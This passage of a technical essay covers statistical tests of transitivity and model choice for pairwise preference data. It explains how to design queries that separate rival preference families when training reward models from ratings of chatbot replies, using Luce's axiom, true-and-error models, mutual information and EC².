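Near-copies again reduce the number of answers the test needs. Suppose A is a corrected copy of B that raters prefer 99% of the time, and C beats D 80% of the time. If A and B are about midway between C and D in quality, A might beat C 35% of the time while B beats D 65% of the time. About 40 answers per pair would then be enough. However, such raters would probably violate strong transitivity as well, and testing that takes three pairs instead of four, so the quadruple condition is most useful when the triples have already passed that test.

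### A third option

To test Luce's Choice Axiom, which economists know as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the analyst asks some raters to choose between A and B, and others to choose the best of A, B and C. Writing $p(A; ABC)$ for the probability of choosing A from all three, the axiom requires

$$\frac{p(A; ABC)}{p(B; ABC)} = \frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}}.$$

The most revealing third option is a near-copy of one of the other two. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B, and C is a light rewording of B. Under Luce's theory, each option gets a third of the choices. But a rater who first decides between the two kinds of reply, then picks a wording at random, chooses A half the time and B a quarter of the time, so adding C changes the odds of A over B from even to 2 to 1. If the analyst already knows that A and B are evenly matched, about 90 three-way choices give an 80% chance of detecting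 this change.

Hidden groups of raters produce the same result. If half the raters always want A and the other half want B or C and don't care which, A again gets half the choices. So a violation rules out Luce's theory for the pooled answers but doesn't show that any individual rater departs from it.

This design is much worse at revealing the shape of the noise. If A beats B 70% of the time and C is as good as B, Luce's theory predicts that A wins 53.8% of three-way choices, while Thurstone's model with independent normal noise predicts 55.7%. Telling these apart would take nearly 6,000 choices. A violation also does not show that the Bradley–Terry model fits pairwise answers badly, because that model describes only pairs. A violation does matter to a developer who wants to use the same scores to predict choices from a longer list.

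### Tversky's gambles

Items chosen at random seldom produce a clear majority cycle, so researchers who want to test for one use a theory that predicts cycles to choose the items.

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the classic example. Tversky used five gambles, *a* to *e*. Gamble *a* offers a 7 in 24 chance of winning $28.00 in 2007 dollars. Each later gamble adds one chance in 24 and lowers the prize by $1.40, so gamble *e* offers an 11 in 24 chance of winning $22.40.

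Participants saw the chances as slices of a wheel, on which neighbouring gambles look almost the same. Someone who ignores the small differences will choose by the prize, and so prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, *c* to *d* and *d* to *e*. But the difference in chances between *a* and *e* is four times as large, and *e* is also worth more on average (10.27 dollars against 8.17). The same person may therefore choose between these two by the chances and prefer *e* to *a*, which completes the cycle. Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. A comparable series of chatbot replies would become slightly less accurate and noticeably more readable at each step.

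Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept eight who seemed prone to cycles, and showed each of them all ten pairs of five gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between. Weak transitivity is a demanding test with five items. If a coin toss decided the majority in each pair, three items would form a ranking 75% of the time, and five items only 12%. Tversky treated each person's majority choice in a pair as their preference, found violations of weak transitivity, and concluded that some people had intransitive preferences.

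Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), disputed this conclusion. They imagine an advisor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer meeting place. When a student offers her two of three places at a time, she picks the alumni center over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times in three. Her preferences are transitive every day but change from day to day, so her choices look irrational until she explains her schedule. The three psychologists had already recommended, in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), that researchers abandon weak stochastic transitivity as a model of transitive individual preferences.

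They also had statistical objections. Participants had to choose even when they were indifferent, and if all three true rates are one half, the observed majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time. The usual significance tests also give wrong results when the best-fitting rates lie on the edge of the region that a condition allows. Iverson and Falmagne corrected for this in 1985 and found that only one of Tversky's violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky over 20 years but fewer than 25 of the correction.

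Counting cycles does not solve the problem either. Regenwetter and colleagues rank the numbers from 0 to 101 and then reverse a single pair. Reversing the pair so that 0 beats 2 creates one cycle, while reversing it so that 0 beats 101 creates 100. An analyst who used the number of cycles to score irrationality would rate these two nearly identical sets of preferences very differently.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested an alternative, that each person's answers come from a changing mixture of strict rankings. Such a mixture has to satisfy the triangle inequality. Six of Tversky's eight participants had rates outside the permitted region, but only one was significantly outside it. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 datasets, two violated the mixture model significantly, and both came from the same student.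 In simulations, their test correctly rejected the mixture model for 77% of 1,000 randomly chosen alternatives, so it had a reasonable chance of finding violations.

*Risky decision making* (2016) lists this replication among three studies that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. These failures are good evidence against a widespread tendency to cycle on these gambles, but weaker evidence that people's preferences are transitive, because a mixture of rankings can fit answers produced in some other way.

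### Asking the same pair twice

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) agreed that the evidence against transitivity was underwhelming, but objected to any test that uses only the overall rates. For example, two people might each answer A–B, B–C and A–C once in each of 100 blocks of questions. One follows the rankings ABC, CAB and BCA in about a third of the blocks each. The other prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 blocks, and the reverse in the other 34. Both choose A over B, B over C and C over A about two-thirds of the time. The first person is transitive in every block and the second in none, so only the combinations of answers within a block can distinguish them.

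Those combinations also contain errors, which Birnbaum estimates by asking each question twice. The true-and-error model assumes that a person's true preference stays the same within a block but may change between blocks. Let $p$ be the probability that a person truly prefers A, and $e$ the probability of an error, which must be below one half. The four possible pairs of answers then have these probabilities:

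$$\begin{aligned}
P(A, A) &= p(1-e)^2 + (1-p)e^2,\\
P(A, B) &= P(B, A) = e(1-e),\\
P(B, B) &= pe^2 + (1-p)(1-e)^2.
\end{aligned}$$

A person changes their answer with probability $R = 2e(1-e)$, whatever their true preference. Solving for $e$ gives

$$e = \tfrac12\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - 2R}\right).$$

For example, if 18% of answers change, the error rate is 10%. Under the model, changes from A to B should also be as common as changes from B to A, which can be tested.

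Repeating a pair can also test the assumption that everyone has the same fixed choice probability. Suppose 60% of all answers favour A. If each answer is an independent draw at that rate, 48% of repeated answers should change. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, gives a case with the same 60% rate in which 63% of true preferences favour A ($p = 0.63$) and 11% of answers misreport the true preference ($e = 0.11$). Only about 20% of answers then change. Around two dozen repeated pairs would usually distinguish the two cases, provided that raters don't remember their earlier answer. To make that less likely, Birnbaum suggests putting many other questions between the two presentations and swapping the buttons, so that a consistent person has to press a different one the second time.

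The same method extends to cycles. Three questions have eight possible combinations of answers, two of which are cycles. The probability of seeing a particular combination is the sum over all eight true patterns of the chance that errors turned one into the other. With a separate error rate for each question, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A has probability

$$P(\text{cycle}) = p_{\text{cycle}}(1-e_1)(1-e_2)(1-e_3) + p_{ABC}(1-e_1)(1-e_2)e_3 + \dots$$

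where the remaining terms cover the other six patterns. Birnbaum illustrates this with invented data from 200 blocks, 71 of which contain this cycle. A model with independent answers predicts 55. Two true patterns, the cycle in 66% of blocks and the ranking ACB in 34%, fit the data almost perfectly with error rates of about 20%. The best model in which every true pattern is transitive fits very badly, with a chi-square of 32.9 on one degree of freedom. Yet the overall rates satisfy the condition that Regenwetter and colleagues tested.

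This makes the design more powerful than any condition on rates alone. Hidden groups and changing moods can explain nearly every other violation in the table, but they can't explain a cycle that the same person repeats within a block more often than errors could produce.

Birnbaum found some cycles of this kind in a 2021 experiment. It used gambles with three equally likely prizes, such as X (15, 15 or 3 pounds), Y (10 pounds for certain) and Z (27, 5 or 5 pounds). X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Each of 22 people answered every question twice in each of 30 sessions. Most people's answers were consistent with transitivity, but seven people showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences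 at least part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence of changing their true preferences during the study.

These results don't contradict the failed replications of Tversky, because both the gambles and the analysis were different. They depend on the assumption that true preferences stay fixed within a session. If someone's preferences change between two presentations of the same question, the model counts the change as an error.

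### Collecting evidence for transitivity

Most tests start from the hypothesis that transitivity holds and look for evidence against it. A small study will usually find none, whether or not the raters are transitive, so this result is a poor basis for fitting a single-scale family. Relying on it is also risky for algorithms that sort items to reduce the number of comparisons. *On testing transitivity in online preference learning* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) points out that a sorting algorithm returns a complete ranking even if the preferences contain a cycle, and that the ranking then depends on the order of the comparisons.

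*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) therefore reverses the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that weak transitivity fails, so rejecting it is positive evidence for a ranking. The test statistic measures how much the observed rates would have to change to form a cycle.

For three items with $n$ answers per pair, take the observed rates round the loop: $q_1$ for A over B, $q_2$ for B over C and $q_3$ for C over A. A cycle needs all three to be on the same side of one half, with some allowance for ties. The cost of moving one rate to exactly one half is

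$$D(q) = 2n\left[q\log(2q) + (1-q)\log(2(1-q))\right].$$

There are two directions in which to form a cycle, and the statistic is the cost of the cheaper one:

$$T = \min\left(\sum_{q_i < 1/2} D(q_i),\; \sum_{q_i > 1/2} D(q_i)\right).$$

With more than three items, the analyst computes $T$ for every triple and keeps the smallest value. At the 5% level, the test rejects the null hypothesis when $T$ exceeds 4.23. This critical value comes from the hardest case in large samples, in which two pairs are exactly tied and the third is completely one-sided. The chance of a false rejection is then

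$$\tfrac12 P(\chi^2_1 > c) + \tfrac14 P(\chi^2_2 > c),$$

which equals 0.05 at $c = 4.23$. Toyoda proved that the critical value is the same for any number of items.

The statistic also gives a quick estimate of how many answers a study needs. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 60% of the time each, the statistic for the expected answers reaches the critical value at about 105 answers per pair. At 55%, it takes about 420. At either sample size, the test would succeed only about half the time.

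Haddenhorst and colleagues had earlier proposed a sequential test, which collects answers until there are enough to decide. Once a pair has a clear winner, the test draws an arrow from winner to loser. It accepts weak transitivity as soon as the remaining arrows could not create a cycle, whichever way they point. Its guarantee holds only if every true rate differs from one half by more than a margin $h$ that the analyst sets in advance.

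Toyoda compared the two tests in simulations with 3, 10 and 15 items and between 100 and 900 answers per pair, setting $h$ to 0.04. In the hardest case for Toyoda's test, its error rate stayed close to 5%. The sequential test's error rate rose with the number of answers and went well above 5%, though its guarantee does not cover the tied pairs in this case. In a milder case, where one pair had a rate of 40% and all the others 60%, neither test made an error in 2,000 runs.

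Neither test was always more powerful. When all the true rates were 55%, the sequential test generally detected transitivity more often. When they were 65%, Toyoda's test reached high power with fewer answers, especially with 15 items. These comparisons set the same maximum number of answers for both tests, so they don't account for the sequential test's ability to stop early. Toyoda's test suits a batch of queries with equal numbers of answers per pair, if all the answers are independent. The sequential test suits a study that can stop at any time, if the analyst can rule out near-ties.

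Neither method can establish strong transitivity. Haddenhorst and colleagues proved that any sequential test of moderate or strong transitivity with guaranteed error rates needs an unlimited number of answers on average in the worst case, because the outer rate may exactly equal the bound. If all three true rates are 70%, for example, strong transitivity holds, but the slightest drop in the outer rate would violate it, and no finite number of answers can rule out a small enough drop. Keeping the rates away from one half solves this problem for weak transitivity, but not for moderate or strong transitivity.

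The tests can give different results on the same triple. Suppose raters prefer A to B 65% of the time, B to C 65% of the time, and A to C 70% of the time. Going around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the rates are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.30. They would form a cycle if the last rate moved up to one half or the other two moved down to one half. With 100 answers per pair, the first change gives a value of 16.5 and the second gives 18.3. $T$ is the smaller value, 16.5, which is well above 4.23, so the answers support weak transitivity. With 20 answers per pair, $T$ is only 3.3, which is too low to support it. A conventional test would not reject transitivity in either case.

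The same rates also test the product rule. The odds of A over B are 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, so Bradley–Terry predicts odds of 3.45 for A over C, or a rate of 77.5%, but the observed rate is 70%. The gap is 0.391 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of $3.68/\sqrt{n}$ that allows for sampling error in all three rates.

| Answers per pair | Toyoda's statistic | Support for weak transitivity at the 5% level | Gap from Bradley–Terry, in standard errors |
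|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3 | No | 0.5 |
| 100 | 16.5 | Yes | 1.1 |
| 400 | 65.8 | Yes | 2.1 |

With 100 answers per pair, the analyst can be confident that A, B and C have a majority ranking, but can't tell whether the Bradley–Terry model fits. With 400, the gap is just large enough to reject the model at the 5% level. If these were the true rates, the analyst would need about 700 answers per pair to have an 80% chance of rejecting it.

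Changing the curve would not help much. The Thurstone model predicts 77.9% for A over C, which is slightly further from the observed rate, and a Laplace curve predicts 75.5%. Lapses could explain the gap only if more than half of all answers were coin flips. If the gap persisted with more data, it would more likely be because A and C are unusually hard to compare, or because the raters don't all share the same scores.

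## Scoring candidate queries by how well they separate the families

The tests from choice theory use three or four items that an analyst has chosen by hand. A developer usually has many more. Two hundred replies to one prompt make 19,900 pairs, and rival families may predict nearly the same answers to most of them. To find the useful pairs, the developer can score them all before any rater sees them.

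Scoring a query by the gap between two families' predictions has two problems. The predictions depend on unknown parameter values, and a family that looks wrong at one setting may fit perfectly at another. The score also ignores where the gap falls, though a ten-point gap is stronger evidence near 99% than near 50%.

### T-optimality

T-optimality, which the statisticians Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed in 1975, accounts for the adjustable parameters. The analyst assumes that one family is true, with particular parameter values, and fits the rival family to the answers that would result. The T-optimal design is the choice of questions that makes the rival's best fit as poor as possible.

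A design here is a list of queries, with a share $w_i$ of the answers going to each. Atkinson and Fedorov measured misfit by squared error. When the answer can only be A or B, a more suitable measure is the divergence

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

where $p$ is the true rate of choosing A and $q$ is the rival's prediction. It equals the average amount by which one answer raises the log-odds of the true family over the rival. The analyst looks for the shares that maximise

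$$T(w) = \min_{\theta} \sum_i w_i\, D\big(p_i \,\|\, q_i(\theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the rival's parameters.

In the earlier spelling example, raters prefer a corrected copy A to the original reply B 99% of the time. Suppose they split evenly when they compare either one with a very different reply C. If the developer asks only about A–B and B–C, the rival Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and $T$ is zero. If the developer divides the answers equally among all three pairs, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts 81% for A over B, 68% for A over C and 32% for B over C. On average, about 30 answers would then make the true family 19 times as likely as Bradley–Terry. The optimal design gives 47% of the answers to A–B and divides the rest equally between the other two pairs, which reduces the total only to about 28. Nearly all of the benefit comes from adding the A–C comparison,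 so the exact shares matter little.

The main drawback of T-optimality is that the analyst has to say in advance which family is true, and with what parameter values. Reversing the roles can change the best design or leave none. If Bradley–Terry is true and the rival can imitate it exactly, $T$ is zero for every design. With three or more families, the analyst also has to compare each pair separately and find a way to combine the results.

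### Information about the family

Mutual information measures how much one answer is expected to reduce the analyst's uncertainty about which family is true, and it treats all the families alike. Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung (2009), in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, used it to compare three theories of forgetting, partly because it works for any number of theories at once.

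The calculation starts with a probability $p(m)$ for each family $m$ and a distribution over that family's parameters. Averaging over the parameters gives the family's prediction for a query:

$$\pi_m = \int P(A \succ B \mid \theta_m)\, p(\theta_m)\, d\theta_m.$$

The overall prediction is the average across families, $\bar\pi = \sum_m p(m)\,\pi_m$.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two answers with probabilities $x$ and $1-x$, it is

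$$h(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x),$$

which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Let $M$ be the identity of the true family and $Y$ the answer. The mutual information is the entropy of $M$ before the answer minus its expected entropy afterwards:

$$I(M;Y) = H(M) - H(M \mid Y) = \sum_m p(m) \sum_y p(y \mid m)\, \log_2 \frac{p(m \mid y)}{p(m)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm equals $p(y \mid m)/p(y)$. Substituting this and collecting terms gives a much simpler formula:

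$$I(M;Y) = h(\bar\pi) - \sum_m p(m)\, h(\pi_m).$$

A query's score is the current uncertainty about its answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the analyst knew the family. A query scores highly when the answer is hard to predict only because the analyst doesn't know which family is true.

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model and a family that allows cycles are equally likely. Bradley–Terry predicts that raters will choose A with probability 0.8, and the cyclic family predicts 0.4. The overall prediction is 0.6, so

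$$I = h(0.6) - \tfrac12 h(0.8) - \tfrac12 h(0.4) = 0.971 - 0.361 - 0.485 = 0.125 \text{ bits}.$$

An answer of A doubles the odds in favour of Bradley–Terry, and an answer of B divides them by three. If Bradley–Terry is true, four answers in five will be A, and the log-odds will rise by an average of $0.8\log 2 - 0.2\log 3 = 0.335$ per answer. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of 2.94, so reaching it takes about nine answers on average. Nine answers are enough 44% of the time, and fifteen are enough 84% of the time.

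When both families predict 0.5 for a query, the answer is as unpredictable as possible but gives $h(0.5) - h(0.5) = 0$ bits about the family. The table compares some other cases, always with two equally likely families.

| Bradley–Terry prediction | Rival's prediction | Entropy of the answer under Bradley–Terry, in bits | Information about the family, in bits | Answers for 95% confidence if Bradley–Terry is true |
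|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 57% | 43% | 0.99 | 0.014 | 75 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.72 | 0.125 | 9 |
| 99% | 85% | 0.08 | 0.057 | 24 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.08 | 0.279 | 5 |

A query on which two families predict 85% and 99% gives four times as much information as one on which they predict 43% and 57%, although the gap is 14 points in both cases. Lapses reduce this advantage. If 10% of answers are coin flips, the information from the first query falls by half and the information from the second by only a fifth. The analyst should therefore include a realistic lapse rate in the families' predictions before ranking queries.

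Scoring queries one at a time can also miss useful combinations. Suppose that in one family, every rater picks A or B at random with equal probability. In another, half the raters truly prefer A and half truly prefer B, and each answer misreports the rater's preference 10% of the time. Both families predict 50% for any single answer, so the query scores zero. Asking the same rater twice scores 0.085 bits, because the random family predicts the two answers will match 50% of the time and the two-group family predicts 82%.

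This problem is worst at the start. If the analyst knows nothing about the individual replies, every family predicts 50% for every pair, so all the scores are zero. The analyst can first collect some ordinary answers to get rough parameter estimates for each family, or can score closed triples and repeated pairs as single units. Scoring a unit with several answers requires the general form of the formula, which sums over all possible combinations of answers.

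### Adaptive design optimization

Scores change as answers arrive. A query that would have separated two families at the outset may no longer do so once one family's parameters have been refit to the answers. Adaptive design optimization therefore recomputes the scores after each answer or batch of answers.

1. Give each family a starting probability, usually the same for all, and give its parameters a distribution that covers the plausible values.
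2. Draw, say, 1,000 parameter settings for each family from that distribution, with equal weights.
3. For every candidate query, compute the prediction of each setting, and take the weighted average within each family.
4. Compute the mutual information of every candidate and put the highest-scoring one to a rater.
5. Multiply each family's probability by the average probability that it assigned to the observed answer, then rescale so that the families' probabilities sum to one.
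6. Within each family, multiply the weight of each setting by the probability that it assigned to the answer, and rescale those weights too.
7. Return to step 3, and stop when one family's probability passes a threshold or the budget runs out.

For 19,900 pairs and two families, step 3 requires about 40 million predictions, which a computer can make quickly if each one is a single logistic function. 200 replies make 1.3 million triples, so the developer may have to shortlist some. After many answers, nearly all the weight will rest on a few settings, and the analyst needs to draw new settings near those. Cavagnaro and colleagues could choose any delays between 1 and 40 seconds, so they used a random search that gradually settles on the best design.

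Crowd workers answer in parallel, so a developer will usually want a batch of queries at each step. It is better to build the batch one query at a time, scoring each candidate by what it adds to the queries already chosen, because the 50 queries with the highest individual scores tend to be versions of the same question. If some queries take longer to answer, the developer can divide each score by the time its query takes.

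All of this assumes that one of the listed families is roughly right. If none is, adaptive selection can concentrate on queries whose answers lead to a misleading conclusion.

### Why active reward learning asks different questions

Developers already choose queries adaptively, but mostly for active reward learning, which assumes one family, usually Bradley–Terry, and looks for the queries that will pin down its parameters or predict its preferences with the fewest answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) describes the usual criteria. Uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose predicted preference is closest to even. D-optimal design makes the region of plausible parameter values as small as possible. G-optimal design reduces the largest variance among the model's predictions.

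None of these scores involves a second family, so a disagreement between families cannot raise them. In the spelling example, a Bradley–Terry model that has learned the rates for A–B and B–C predicts that A will beat C 99% of the time. Uncertainty sampling would therefore rank A–C near the bottom. D-optimal design would too, unless the score gap were still very uncertain. This is because one answer gives $p(1-p)$ of information about a score gap, which is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.0099 for this one. But if a rival family predicts 50%, A–C is the best query in the table.

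Some researchers use mutual information for active reward learning, which makes the two goals easy to confuse. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied a robot that learns how a person wants it to carry things. It chooses queries by the mutual information between the answer and the reward weights $w$, which for a pairwise query is

$$I(w;Y) = h(\bar\pi) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[h(\pi_w)\right].$$

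This is the earlier formula with reward weights in place of families. The two formulas can rank queries in opposite orders. If half of the plausible Bradley–Terry settings predict 0.9 for a query and the other half predict 0.1, the answer gives 0.53 bits of information about the weights. But if the rival family's settings split the same way, both families predict 0.5 on average, and the answer gives no information about which family is correct.

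The method of Merker and colleagues works well for its own purpose. It first identifies which features of the task a person's earlier demonstrations taught properly. The robot then starts with low uncertainty about those features, high uncertainty about the ones the person neglected, and near certainty that irrelevant objects don't matter. In simulations with a robot arm, this improved on the standard active method by up to 30.8% with few queries. The robot can also tell people which features to attend to, and in a user study these explanations significantly improved the learned reward. The explanations would be a bad idea in a test between families, though, because someone who has just heard which feature to compare may not choose as they usually would.

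Zhao and Jun's method asks about the pair whose winner is least certain, measured by the width of the confidence interval for the score gap minus the size of the estimated gap. A pair therefore drops out once its interval excludes zero. When many unrelated pairs have clear winners and one is nearly tied, G-optimal design collects about as many answers for each clear pair as for the close one. Zhao and Jun's method soon stops asking about the clear pairs and uses the remaining queries on the close one.

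They tested it on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, choosing queries in batches of 50 and averaging over 50 runs. It consistently predicted unseen preferences better than random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design and two other methods. D-optimal design did well early on but stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. Every method fitted the same Bradley–Terry model to fixed features from a language model, so the results are not evidence that this family is better than another.

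Other results are much less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons of its own latest replies without fitting a separate reward model. The active method finds the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then takes the pairs of replies with the largest difference in implied reward. AI judges supplied the preferences. Across models of up to 7 billion parameters, the active method brought negligible gains in win rate over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

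The active method did help in one case, when Oh and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless. Random selection lowered the model's average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. The active method kept the score almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well in general because a model's own fresh replies already provide plenty to learn from.

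These findings don't really conflict with Zhao and Jun's, because the selection rules are almost opposites. One rule picks pairs with large differences in reward, and the other picks pairs whose difference is unresolved. Zhao and Jun also worked with a fixed pool of human answers, where labels are expensive and computing time is relatively cheap.

Random selection is likely to do worse at separating families, because most pairs may not distinguish them. In one comparison of two curves for how people weigh probabilities, with the parameters fixed, the curves predicted different choices for only 201 of 5,940 pairs of gambles. Someone picking pairs at random would need about 30 tries, on average, to find one such pair.

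### Equivalence class edge cutting

Choosing the best query at each step does not always give the best sequence. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, proved that choosing queries by how much information they give about the family can take on the order of $n/\log n$ times as many queries as the best strategy, where $n$ is the number of hypotheses. This happens because some queries are informative only in combination, which is also why the repeated question looked worthless. Their alternative, equivalence class edge cutting (EC²), has a guarantee against such failures.

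The scoring is easiest to follow when answers have no noise. Each parameter setting of a family is then a hypothesis that fixes the answer to every query, and the family is a class of these hypotheses. The analyst wants to know which class contains the true hypothesis, but doesn't care which hypothesis it is.

An older method called generalized binary search ignores the families and picks the query that eliminates the most probability on average. Golovin and colleagues show that this can take far more queries than necessary. Suppose there are 100 equally likely hypotheses, where hypotheses 1 to 99 belong to one family and hypothesis 100 is a family by itself. Raters choose the left-hand item in query 1 only if hypothesis 1 is true, in query 2 only if hypothesis 2 is true, and so on. The best strategy is to ask query 100 and stop. But every query eliminates the same amount of probability on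 average, so binary search may start with query 1 and work upwards, which takes about 50 queries. With $n$ hypotheses, it needs about $n/2$ times the optimal number.

EC² connects every two hypotheses from different families with an edge whose weight is the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out the hypothesis at either end. The method selects the query that cuts the most weight on average, relative to its cost, and stops when no edges remain. In the example, all 99 edges lead to hypothesis 100. Query 100 cuts all of them whatever the answer, while query 1 cuts about two on average, so EC² selects query 100 first.

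To handle noise, the analyst adds noisy copies of each hypothesis. Suppose there are 30 queries and the rater will answer exactly one of them wrongly, at random. Each hypothesis then becomes 30 copies, each with a different answer reversed and a thirtieth of the original probability. All the copies stay in the same family, so EC² doesn't choose queries just to find out which answer was wrong. If every pair of original hypotheses disagrees on at least three queries, a full set of answers will still identify the right one. *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (2020) groups each theory of risky choice with its noisy versions in the same way.

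Golovin and colleagues proved that the expected cost of EC² is at most

$$2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\right) + 1$$

times that of the best possible strategy, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely hypothesis, counting the noisy copies. With 100 equally likely hypotheses, this factor is about 10. With 30 copies of each, it is 17. These are upper limits, and in the example EC² matches the best strategy exactly.

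The guarantee is much weaker for families like Bradley–Terry, in which every answer is partly random. Thirty answers can form more than a billion patterns, and each possible pattern needs its own copy. If the least likely pattern has a probability of $10^{-30}$, the factor is 139. This is useless, because if all queries cost the same, asking all 30 costs at most 30 times the optimum. The edges also won't all disappear, because, as *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out, some uncertainty usually remains even after every test. Golovin and colleagues therefore set a more modest goal of reaching the decision that a full set of answers would have supported.

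Noise causes another difficulty. If all the families agree that both answers to a query are equally likely, the answer still eliminates half of the copies in every family. This cuts three-quarters of the edge weight, although the analyst has learned nothing about which family is true.

For large problems, Golovin and colleagues use a faster approximation that they call EffECXtive. It scores a query by the expected rise in the sum of the families' squared probabilities:

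$$\sum_y p(y) \sum_m p(m \mid y)^2 - \sum_m p(m)^2.$$

For the query with predictions of 0.8 and 0.4, the sum rises from 0.5 to an average of 0.583, so the score is 0.083. The query with two predictions of 0.5 scores zero, as it should. But like mutual information, this score is zero for the first half of a repeated question, so the analyst still has to score both halves together.

Golovin and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 simulated people, each of whom chose between gambles according to one of four economic theories. When the analyst knew the parameter values, EffECXtive identified the right theory most accurately, followed by information gain and then random selection. Uncertainty sampling and generalized binary search did significantly worse than random selection. This is evidence against reusing standard active-learning rules to tell theories apart. When the parameters could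 take several values, information gain did slightly better than EffECXtive, and both still beat random selection. In later simulations, Ray found that EC² needed significantly fewer tests than information gain.

Mutual information seems a sensible default for reward models, since it is simple and did well in both of Golovin and colleagues' simulations. A developer can check that choice by simulating raters and counting how often each method leads to the wrong family.

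### Experiments with people

Cavagnaro and colleagues' experiments were the first to use adaptive design optimization to separate theories of forgetting with real participants. Psychologists had struggled for years to tell apart three curves for how the chance of recalling something falls with time $t$:

- a power curve, $a(t+1)^{-b}$
- an exponential curve, $ae^{-bt}$
- a hyperbolic curve, $a/(1+bt)$

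In each trial, participants studied six words, read other words aloud for a set delay to prevent rehearsal, and then typed the words they remembered. The experimenters ran the procedure four times. Each run had five stages with a new participant at each, for 20 people in all. At every stage the algorithm chose three delays, and the participant did nine trials at each delay, which gave 54 remembered-or-forgotten results per delay.

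The table gives the probability of each curve at the end of each run, starting from one third.

| Run | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.525 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.886 | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.343 | 0.507 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Runs 2 and 4 clearly favoured the power curve, though only run 4 was decisive by the usual standards. Runs 1 and 3 could not rule out any of the curves.

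The algorithm began with delays of 1, 7 and 12 seconds, where the power curve predicted a much steeper decline than the others. In run 2, the first participant's results raised the probability of the power curve from 0.33 to 0.58. The algorithm then moved to delays of 1, 11 and 36 seconds, and the next participant's results raised the probability to 0.91. In run 3, the first participant's results also favoured the power curve, and the algorithm chose very similar delays for the second. But that person remembered fewer words, especially after the longest delay, and the hyperbolic curve became the most probable.

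Pooling data from different people may be part of the trouble. The analysis passed its estimates from one participant to the next as if everyone in a run shared the same parameters, so differences between people could be mistaken for evidence about the curve. A developer who pools answers from many raters faces the same risk, and can reduce it by modeling differences between raters in every family.

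Researchers then applied the method to choices between gambles, which are closer to pairwise queries about replies. In *Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments*, Cavagnaro, Gonzalez and colleagues (2013) showed in simulations that it could separate expected utility theory from three rivals, including two versions of prospect theory. In prospect theory, people feel losses more strongly than equal gains and distort probabilities when weighing outcomes.

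Psychologists also used the method with real participants to compare several formulas for that distortion. No single formula suited everyone, though two of them were most often the best fit. In one of their simulations, the simulated person gave the wrong answer a quarter of the time, and the algorithm chose 30 pairs of gambles that successfully separated the true formula from the hypothesis of no distortion. But when the researchers analysed the same answers with five candidates instead of two, the true formula's probability was only 0.29. Queries that separate two families may not separate either of them from a third, so all the serious rivals need to be on the list before the first query.

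Golovin and colleagues tried EffECXtive on 11 people, each of whom made 30 choices between gambles in which they could win $10, lose $10 or do neither. They paid each participant according to one of these choices, picked at random. Most participants favoured the gamble with the higher expected value, which is unsurprising given how numerate they were. Two participants' choices fitted prospect theory better.

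Ray extended this to six theories and 30 rounds, with 57 people at two Californian universities. The theories were expected value, constant relative risk aversion, two versions of prospect theory, and two in which people weigh a gamble's average, spread and skewness. Prospect theory described the largest number of people, followed by expected value. Averaged over all participants, the probabilities gave little support to constant relative risk aversion or to the theories based on average, spread and skewness.

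An adaptive experiment with real payments also gives people a reason to lie. Someone who works out how the algorithm responds could give false answers early on to get more generous gambles later. Ray compared 27 participants in an ordinary condition with 30 in a condition designed to reveal such manipulation. The mix of theories that best described participants did not differ significantly between the groups. Ray also checked response times, reasoning that scheming takes longer, and found no sign of manipulation. A modest effect could go undetected in groups this small, but Ray also argues that manipulation was infeasible in practice.

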